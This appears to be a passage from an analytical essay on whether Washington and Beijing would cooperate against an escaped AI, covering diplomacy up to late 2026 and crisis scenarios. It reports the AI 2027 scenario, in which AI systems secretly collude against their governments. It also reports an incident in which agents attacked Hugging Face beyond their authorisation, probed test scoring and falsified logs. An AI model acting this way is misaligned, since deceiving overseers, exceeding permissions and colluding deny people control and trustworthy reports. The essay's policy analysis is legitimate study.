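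Both models therefore predict that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible between rival governments. They differ on repeated play, which can support restraint in the first model but worsens competition in Root's, so it is risky to assume that Washington and Beijing will cooperate simply because they have to keep dealing with each other. If the two countries already routinely sabotage each other when a rogue AI appears, each will also have good reason to blame the other for the AI's first attacks.

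In both models, the shared danger makes cooperation possible only because the modellers gave it enough weight. Abraham and colleagues also study only whether countries slow down before AGI exists. A government that refused to slow down might still help contain a rogue AI afterwards.

### A bargain between the AI systems

Only the two countries make choices in these models. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario with two endings. It describes what might happen if the countries' AI systems could bargain too.

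In one ending, the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems secretly pursue their own goals while their governments rely on them for advice. The two countries are in an arms race that frightens their citizens, and the systems help negotiate a peace agreement. Under the agreement, the systems will design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty on both countries. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve them both, but the systems build it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American system remains under human control, and the Chinese system betrays Beijing for a share of the resources in space.

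*AI 2027* is a written scenario, so it is not evidence that AI systems would behave this way. It assumes that the two systems could negotiate without their governments understanding the bargain, and that each would trust the other enough to complete it. Rival AI systems might instead fear betrayal as much as rival governments do. The scenario solves this problem by giving the two systems a shared design for a successor.

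The story includes a danger missing from the war games. In the first ending, the two governments sign an agreement with each other, and neither makes a separate peace with an AI, but their AI systems use the agreement to unite against them. The systems can do this because the governments let them design the means of verification. The governments could make such collusion harder by using inspectors and equipment that neither system helped design, as long as people could still understand what they were inspecting.

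## What Washington and Beijing have done about AI risk since 2023

The American officials who played RAND's rogue AI game wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set one up, almost three years after they first signed the same statement on the dangers of AI.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The Bletchley Declaration came out of a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1 November 2023. In it, twenty-eight countries and the European Union warned that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The declaration imposed no specific obligations. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its limits on the sale of AI chips to China two weeks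 earlier. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading AI companies on testing new models before release.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting, and none had taken place when Biden left office eight months later. Washington wanted to discuss safety separately from the dispute over chips, but Beijing seems to have regarded them as one subject.

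In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a longer document on military AI that contained the same principle. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It also covered only the decision itself, so a president could still act on a false warning from an AI system that interprets radar and satellite data.

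### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, was more interested in staying ahead of China in AI than in regulating the technology. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States refused to sign a general statement on AI that China signed.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since his own in 2017. Relations were already tense over AI. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

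Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI in May but did not formalise it, according to the Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, saw the meeting as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stan (2026) was more critical in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointing out that the leaders had signed nothing on AI. That was true of the May meeting, but the idea of a dialogue became a written agreement a week after her article appeared.

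### AI agents in other people's systems

Between the two summits, AI agents attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

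The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by the US government broadcaster Voice of America. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to suspect the American government, and Washington could not honestly have told it who was responsible.

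Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Because Australia is a close American ally, it could raise the matter with the US government and OpenAI without first wondering whether the United States had attacked it on purpose.

Published accounts of these incidents do not name any Chinese system that the agents entered. China still had reason to worry about the July attack, because Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and an intruder there could in principle tamper with software that Chinese developers use. There is no public sign that Washington warned Beijing privately. Chinese officials could read the companies' public disclosures, and Beijing does not appear to have complained formally, demanded an explanation or offered help. It said in general terms that it takes AI safety seriously.

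The incidents were a weak test of how the two governments would behave, because OpenAI could still stop its agents and the damage was almost entirely on the American side. Beijing did not visibly exploit the situation, but it had little to gain from doing so. The incidents did change the discussion, since officials and analysts now had a real example of what they might need to warn each other about.

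### The agreement of 25 September

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese account was much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions the subject in one sentence and gives no detail beyond its headline.

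Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last evening, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents' passages on AI.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
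| Status | The countries have "established" it | The countries agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments were describing the same agreement, and they disagreed mainly over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all of it "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry would neither confirm nor deny this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it continued to use the term "AI".

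The difference in terms would matter only if the two sides later argued about what the channel covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and by that definition no incident so far would count, including the attack on Hugging Face. Trump uses the word much more broadly, so Washington probably means the same thing as Beijing, but neither text defines its term.

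The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on crisis communication between the two armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most that was possible given the two countries' relationship. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In terms of relative-gains theory, each side still thinks a small advantage could decide the contest.

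### What the channel lacks

The texts of September 2026 refer only to "incidents", whereas the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow listed the events that each had to report. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

Specialists who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would have met Triolo's test but probably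 not Chan's. The Australian breach would probably have met neither. A low threshold would give the two sides practice using the channel, but it might bury an important warning among trivial ones.

Neither text names the people who would send and receive warnings. Triolo thought each side would need technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. An engineer would understand the incident best, but only a political leader could decide to share information about it or to believe the other side's explanation. Without agreed contacts, a warning could take hours to pass between engineers and leaders in each capital.

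An even larger gap involves companies, which run the most advanced systems and would usually be the first to know that one had escaped. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed such a law in 2025, but the reports go to a state office rather than to the federal officials who deal with Beijing. In July OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, and no channel between governments could have worked faster. A company might also hesitate to report a failure if it expected the details to reach its Chinese competitors.

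The two countries have a poor record with hotlines. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. China withdrew communication in protest each time, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline working even when they were quarrelling. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore close the AI channel just when an attack of unknown origin made it most useful.

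The two militaries nonetheless held talks in the autumn of 2026. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and a maritime meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. At the maritime meeting, officers reviewed the past year under agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. The AI channel has no comparable rules or routine. Outside observers will have more reason to take it seriously if it acquires them.

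Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in Beijing, was more hopeful about the channel because it requires the two sides only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Gorbachev made the same argument for starting with practical arrangements. Sun said these arrangements should include contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. By September the two governments had announced none of them.

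### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Sharing testing methods would go further than a warning line, but Bessent described this only as an expectation, and the September texts do not mention it.

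Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public opening remarks were about trade, Iran and their friendship (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control". Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September.

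The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement. By his account, the presidents wanted people to have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and did not want the technology to act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ in scope, since the first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, similarly asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

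The evidence for this understanding is little more than Bessent's word. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the rule would work. The two presidents probably did express a shared view, since Xi's published remarks are consistent with Bessent's account. But there is stronger evidence for the nuclear sentence of November 2024, because both governments put it in writing. Verifying compliance would also be very hard, because an inspector who examined a weapon could not easily tell whether its operators had left the decision to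 the software.

On the day of the summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made a stronger claim, that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish such guardrails for AI safety. The published official statements do not support this. The passages of the Chinese account quoted by other news organisations refer to cooperation and human control, and Bessent, who had good reason to publicise an agreement on guardrails, described only the military one. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The phrase "minimum guardrails" may be someone's summary of the talk about human control, but it should not count as a commitment by either government.

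The nuclear declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin on the same day does not mention AI either. Both governments had promised a session of the AI dialogue for November, but public reports by the end of the month described no separate session. The governments may consider that the presidents' conversation met the promise, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. No one had announced by the end of November that the incident channel was working.

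The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami, planned for 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* that he said only that China would be represented in some way. Tariffs are likely to take up much of any meeting, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

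### Copying, chips and speed

While their officials were preparing these talks, the two governments were also trying to hold each other back. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to give it some of the other's abilities without repeating the original work. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

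The quarrel over copying could make Washington less willing to warn Beijing about dangerous faults in AI models. Suppose an American company found a fault that made its model likely to escape control. If Chinese models had learned from that model's answers, some might share the fault, and Beijing would need to know. But a detailed warning would also reveal more to Chinese engineers about how the American model works. An American official who already believed that China was stealing the technology would want to say as little as possible.

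On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best chip China could still buy, under licence, was Nvidia's H200, which the company ranks in its second tier. Bessent said China was ordering few of them because it wanted to develop its own.

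China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation had used the meeting to protest against technology restrictions. This time Beijing accepted talks on AI while new restrictions were taking effect. Beijing may have come to fear AI accidents more, but Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered The Straits Times a different explanation. She thought Beijing wanted to stop a spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. Her explanation fits the timing well, and if she is right, China could lose interest in the dialogue once Trump is no longer useful.

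The rivalry also affects how Washington would interpret an attack. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. An official who held that view would readily suspect China if an unknown AI attacked an American port.

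Neither government has been willing to slow AI development for the sake of safety. A few weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Just before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured call to keep AI under human control. But Xi's call did not commit China to a slower pace, and Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up.

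Even some Americans who want to slow AI development fear a Chinese lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds on 12 September, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Both governments still act as if the expected gain from accelerating outweighed the shared harm, to use the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model of the race.

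### Promised and practised

| Level | Promised on AI | Practised by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not exploiting the rival's distress | Nothing explicit | No known violation, but no serious test |
| Warning | The incident channel | No known warning |
| Acting in parallel | Human control of nuclear use; by Bessent's account, of major military action too | Each side says so, and neither can check |
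| Acting on a joint plan | Talks, and a general action plan for the relationship | Nothing on AI |
| Sharing secrets or control | Nothing, though Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | Nothing, while Washington restricts chips |

The second level, warning, is the only one for which the two governments have agreed on a specific mechanism. They have promised to build a channel, but not to use it in any stated circumstances. Neither government has published a rule that would require it to disclose an escaped AI.

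Parallel action is harder to judge. Both governments have said that people should control nuclear weapons, and both may well keep to this, but they would probably have done so without talking to each other. Coordination would be easier to recognise if one side did something it would otherwise have avoided, as Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush did with their short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Washington could, for example, require its companies to report escaped AI agents within a day and invite Beijing to do the same. This would not require a treaty or any exchange of secrets, and it would give the two governments something to communicate through the channel.

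## Whether the two would unite against a rogue AI

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has said what it would do for the other if an AI escaped. Writers in both countries disagree about whether the two would unite. Most of them discuss how to prevent an escape, so some of their arguments apply poorly after one has happened.

### Shared survival

Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He points out that hostile governments have worked together before on the ozone layer, infectious disease and the spread of nuclear weapons. The Hong Kong philosopher Wong (2026), in *Can China and the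 U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, also thinks that humanity has no choice but to come together. But a rogue AI could offer one government help against another, which none of the common dangers in Greminger's examples could do.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, makes a less idealistic version of the argument. It starts from the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's hold on power, and the Party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a new model. Beijing could therefore work with Washington without trusting it. This argument is stronger than Greminger's because the Party has always been willing to make great sacrifices to protect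 its rule.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, finds some signs of this fear. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and an official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. But Chan thinks Chinese policymakers regard runaway AI as a distant prospect, partly because China's companies have less computing power. Most of China's AI rules deal with more immediate worries, such as deepfakes of political leaders.

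Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, and the United States has since withdrawn one of the most important, President Biden's executive order on AI. Even if both governments list the same risks, they could still disagree about whether a rogue AI is more dangerous than the other country.

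### Lasting rivalry

Many people in China suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold their country back. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". China is behind and would lose its chance to catch up if everyone slowed down, so its officials have an obvious motive to say this.

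The suspicion has some basis, though. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials supported safety talks because they would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. A Chinese negotiator who read this would have good reason to reveal as little as possible. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. He says it took more than a year to negotiate the single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024. The negotiation was difficult partly because Russia had opposed similar language and Beijing did not want to be seen disagreeing with Moscow.

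Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology, break its promises and then demand more. Their main example is the American company Westinghouse, whose reactor China chose for its nuclear programme in 2006. Over the next decade, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The example shows that China can use a partnership to catch up, but the bargain they predicted has not happened so far. Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 without getting looser limits on chips, and Washington tightened those limits two months later.

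Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Most of the quarrel is therefore about who should slow down, and fighting an AI that had already escaped would not require China to stay behind. Still, the officials who received an American warning would have spent years looking for hidden motives behind American safety proposals.

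### Preparation first

A third group of writers puts more weight on what the governments have practised than on what they feel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, recommends small, separate projects that both sides can test and adjust without agreeing about politics. His essay appears in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection that opens with a piece by Chan. In the same collection, Zheng Lefeng writes that the two countries should aim to keep dangerous AI away from third parties and leave each other's development alone.

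The United States and the Soviet Union used Zheng's approach when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrained other countries more than it restrained them. The approach works better against terrorists than against a rogue AI, because an escaped AI would probably come from one of the two rivals' own programmes.

Governments that set up a hotline do not necessarily use it. Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2023 to restore a military hotline that China had suspended the year before, but they have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Governments also tend to prepare only after a scare. The Soviet-American hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the AI incident channel followed the attack on Hugging Face. People who want governments to prepare before a crisis therefore depend partly on the fear that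 the optimists describe, and that fear has to come from an accident small enough to survive.

### Who is attacking

Players in RAND's game wanted to confront China until they learned that an AI was responsible. In a real crisis, nobody could tell both governments this. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that AI agents found in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

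The best evidence might be damage to the country under suspicion. Suppose Beijing starts out 60% sure that Washington launched the AI on purpose. It then sees the AI doing serious harm in the United States. Beijing thinks this would happen 90% of the time with an escaped AI and 30% of the time with an American weapon. The probability of an escape rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%

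That is a large change, but it leaves a one-in-three chance of an attack. Beijing would be right not to dismiss it, because weapons can harm their owners. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

Washington could also share technical evidence from the company that built the AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Center for American Progress that she thinks Americans could influence China just by showing honestly what they have observed. The think tank suggests a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. Chinese engineers who had studied one real case could judge the next one faster. But a government could falsify such evidence, and so could the AI, as OpenAI's agents did with their logs.

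### Whose laboratory built it

The country where the AI originated would know the most about how to stop it but also have the most to hide. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, Moscow told other countries nothing until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Shame and secrecy delayed the warning but did not prevent cooperation afterwards. A two-day delay might matter much more with an AI that could copy itself.

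If the AI were Chinese, Schaefer's podcast suggests that Beijing would shut outsiders out, as it did during COVID-19, rather than share what had happened. If it were American, Beijing would find it easier to accept the facts in public, but it could blame Washington and might demand something in return for its help. American leaders would find it less embarrassing to report such an accident if they already had a duty to do so before it happened.

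The rogue AI might also be the product of both countries. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and according to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones. An American company could adapt a Chinese model and lose control of it. Each government would then have a reason to call it the other's creation, and no single company would fully understand it.

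### Capture or bargain

An escaped AI would be valuable as well as dangerous. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises American policymakers to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to "prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Chinese policymakers reading this would expect the United States to do so in an emergency, and would be foolish not to consider doing the same.

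A government that captures a copy of the AI but cannot control it gains little, and might accidentally release it again. This should discourage capture if leaders understand the danger. But engineers who keep a copy on a machine cut off from all networks will think they have it under control, and they need a copy to study how it behaves. From the outside, neither government could tell whether the other was studying the AI to defeat it or to build a better one.

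The AI might also offer one side a deal. Stalin could rule out peace with Hitler because he knew what Hitler wanted, but Washington and Beijing might know nothing about the AI's aims. Suppose it offered Beijing the plans of American submarines in return for leaving a few servers running. It could deliver the plans at once, so Beijing would not have to trust it, and leaving the servers on would seem a small concession. Washington could ask Beijing to promise to report any such offer, but it might not believe Beijing, just as Stalin did not believe what Roosevelt told him about the Bern talks.

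Beijing would have strong reasons to refuse an offer from the AI. An AI that could steal American plans could also steal Chinese ones, and the Party has little tolerance for any organisation it does not control. Beijing would be most tempted to accept if the war against the AI seemed lost, or if it believed that Washington had already accepted an offer.

### Opening systems to the rival

Containment may require some of the same openness that makes arms control difficult. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, its security systems and their weaknesses. Sullivan adds that it is harder for an inspector to discover everything an algorithm can do than to count missiles.

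Each government could search its own machines, so much of the work would need no inspectors. The company that built the AI could provide a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the AI's files, which would let Chinese engineers recognise an exact copy but not reconstruct the AI. If the AI made small changes to its own files, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the engineers would need to know how the AI behaves and which software flaws it uses to break into computers. American intelligence agencies might be using some of those flaws against China, and would lose the ability to do so if they reported them.

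The shutdown itself is harder to check. Washington could see that a Chinese data centre had stopped operating, but it couldn't tell whether Beijing had erased the AI or moved a copy elsewhere.

### Time

Chinese officials may expect to manage a rogue AI without much help. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's likely response as shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. The government has imposed a regional blackout before, cutting most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

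An internet blackout might slow an AI from abroad if Beijing ordered it early enough. It would do less to stop copies already inside the country, which could keep running on local networks, and Chinese engineers would find it harder to exchange information with anyone. If Beijing thinks a blackout can seal the country, it may also pass the buck, leaving Washington to deal with the AI and expecting to come out of the crisis stronger.

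Diplomacy is slow even when both sides want it to succeed. Britain and the Soviet Union took three weeks after the German invasion of June 1941 to sign an agreement to help each other. A rogue AI might spread around the world in far less time. But it would depend on chips, electricity and cooling, and a crude AI might take weeks to do serious damage. Nobody knows how fast a real one would be, so the case for preparing beforehand rests on the plausible risk that it could act before governments reach an agreement.

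### After victory

Each government would also consider its position afterwards. Whichever had switched off more of its data centres would be weaker against its rival, so both might prefer to build AI systems that hunt the rogue one. Each would also worry that the other had kept a copy of the rogue AI, or had left software in its rival's networks while searching them.

Germany surrendered on a known date, after which the Allies needed each other less. Washington and Beijing might not be able to tell when the last copy of a rogue AI was gone. Even though smallpox patients were easy to recognise, WHO inspectors took about two years after the last natural case to certify that the disease was gone. The two governments could therefore have a reason to keep cooperating for years. They would also have a permanent excuse to keep their hunting systems running and to demand access to each other's machines.

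### A request to shut down Chinese data centres

Imagine that a model built by an American company has copied itself into 40 data centres, 31 in the United States and nine in China. Washington uses the incident channel to name the nine and asks Beijing to shut them down within 12 hours. Two of the nine also do work for the Chinese armed forces.

Beijing could easily meet the lowest level of cooperation by not exploiting America's distress. It would leave its forces around Taiwan where they were and stop its hackers from adding to the damage. The army would probably still want to raise its readiness in case the story was false, and Washington might mistake this for preparation to attack. Telling the Americans beforehand would make that mistake less likely. Secretly saving a copy of the AI would be more tempting than moving against Taiwan, because the Americans would be less likely to notice.

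At the level of warning, Washington would ask Beijing whether it had found the AI in the nine data centres or anywhere else. Beijing would first worry about how Washington knew about those centres. The company might have traced the AI's messages, or American spies might already have been inside. A full answer would also reveal how well Beijing monitors its own networks. Beijing would probably confirm what the Americans already knew and be slower to mention other places.

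Acting in parallel would mean shutting down the data centres with Chinese staff and without American supervision. Let *q* be Beijing's estimate of the probability that the request is honest. Refusing an honest request loses *R*, because the AI keeps spreading, and obeying a dishonest one loses *F*. Beijing should obey if

*q* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *R*)

Say that *R* is 80. For the seven commercial data centres, *F* is 30, so Beijing should shut them down if it is at least 27% sure that Washington is honest. For the two military ones, *F* is 200, because an American attack might follow, and the threshold rises to 71%. If Beijing is 67% sure, as in the earlier example, it will shut down only the commercial centres, and the AI will survive in the military ones, where it could do the most harm.

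Beijing can improve its estimate by searching the places named in the request. It could disconnect one data centre and look for the AI there. Suppose Beijing thinks it would have a 95% chance of finding a copy if Washington was being honest, and a 40% chance if the request was a trick, since an American weapon might be there too. Finding one would raise *q* from 67% to 83%, enough to justify shutting down the military data centres as well. The search might take hours, so Washington has a reason to send its evidence with the request.

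The fourth level, a joint plan, might be necessary because both countries would need to shut down their data centres at the same moment. If the Chinese data centres shut down first, the AI could notice and move more copies to American or other machines. Beijing would ask for proof that the 31 American data centres were shutting down too, and each government would fear being the only one to switch off. Rivals usually deal with this fear by taking small steps in turn, but small steps would warn the AI. The two governments would do much better with a procedure they had already agreed on and rehearsed.

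Beijing would almost certainly refuse the highest level, which would mean letting American engineers in or running an American detection program on Chinese military machines. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals could hide backdoors, or secret ways in, in systems they build together. Washington would be just as unwilling to hand over the complete model, but it could give Chinese engineers the fingerprint and a description of the AI's behaviour and let them write their own detection program.

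On these assumptions, Beijing would probably restrain itself, confirm part of the list and shut down the commercial data centres on its own. It would find the request much harder to grant during a crisis over Taiwan, when *F* would be higher and *q* lower. If the AI were Chinese and Beijing sent the request, Washington would reason similarly, but would also have to get private companies to turn off their most valuable machines.

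### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from racing to dominate the world with AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making such an attempt would start with covert cyberattacks on the project and, if necessary, go on to bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of sabotage already restrains the powers, and they want governments to make the threat clearer and build data centres far from cities. One of their reasons for sabotage is that a rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone.

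Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025) that states would see too little of each other's progress to know when to strike, and couldn't be sure that an attack would delay a project for long. The largest projects need enormous data centres, which satellites can find, so the threat of sabotage has some credibility. But it works only before an AI escapes, because bombing one data centre would achieve little once copies were running in 40 places.

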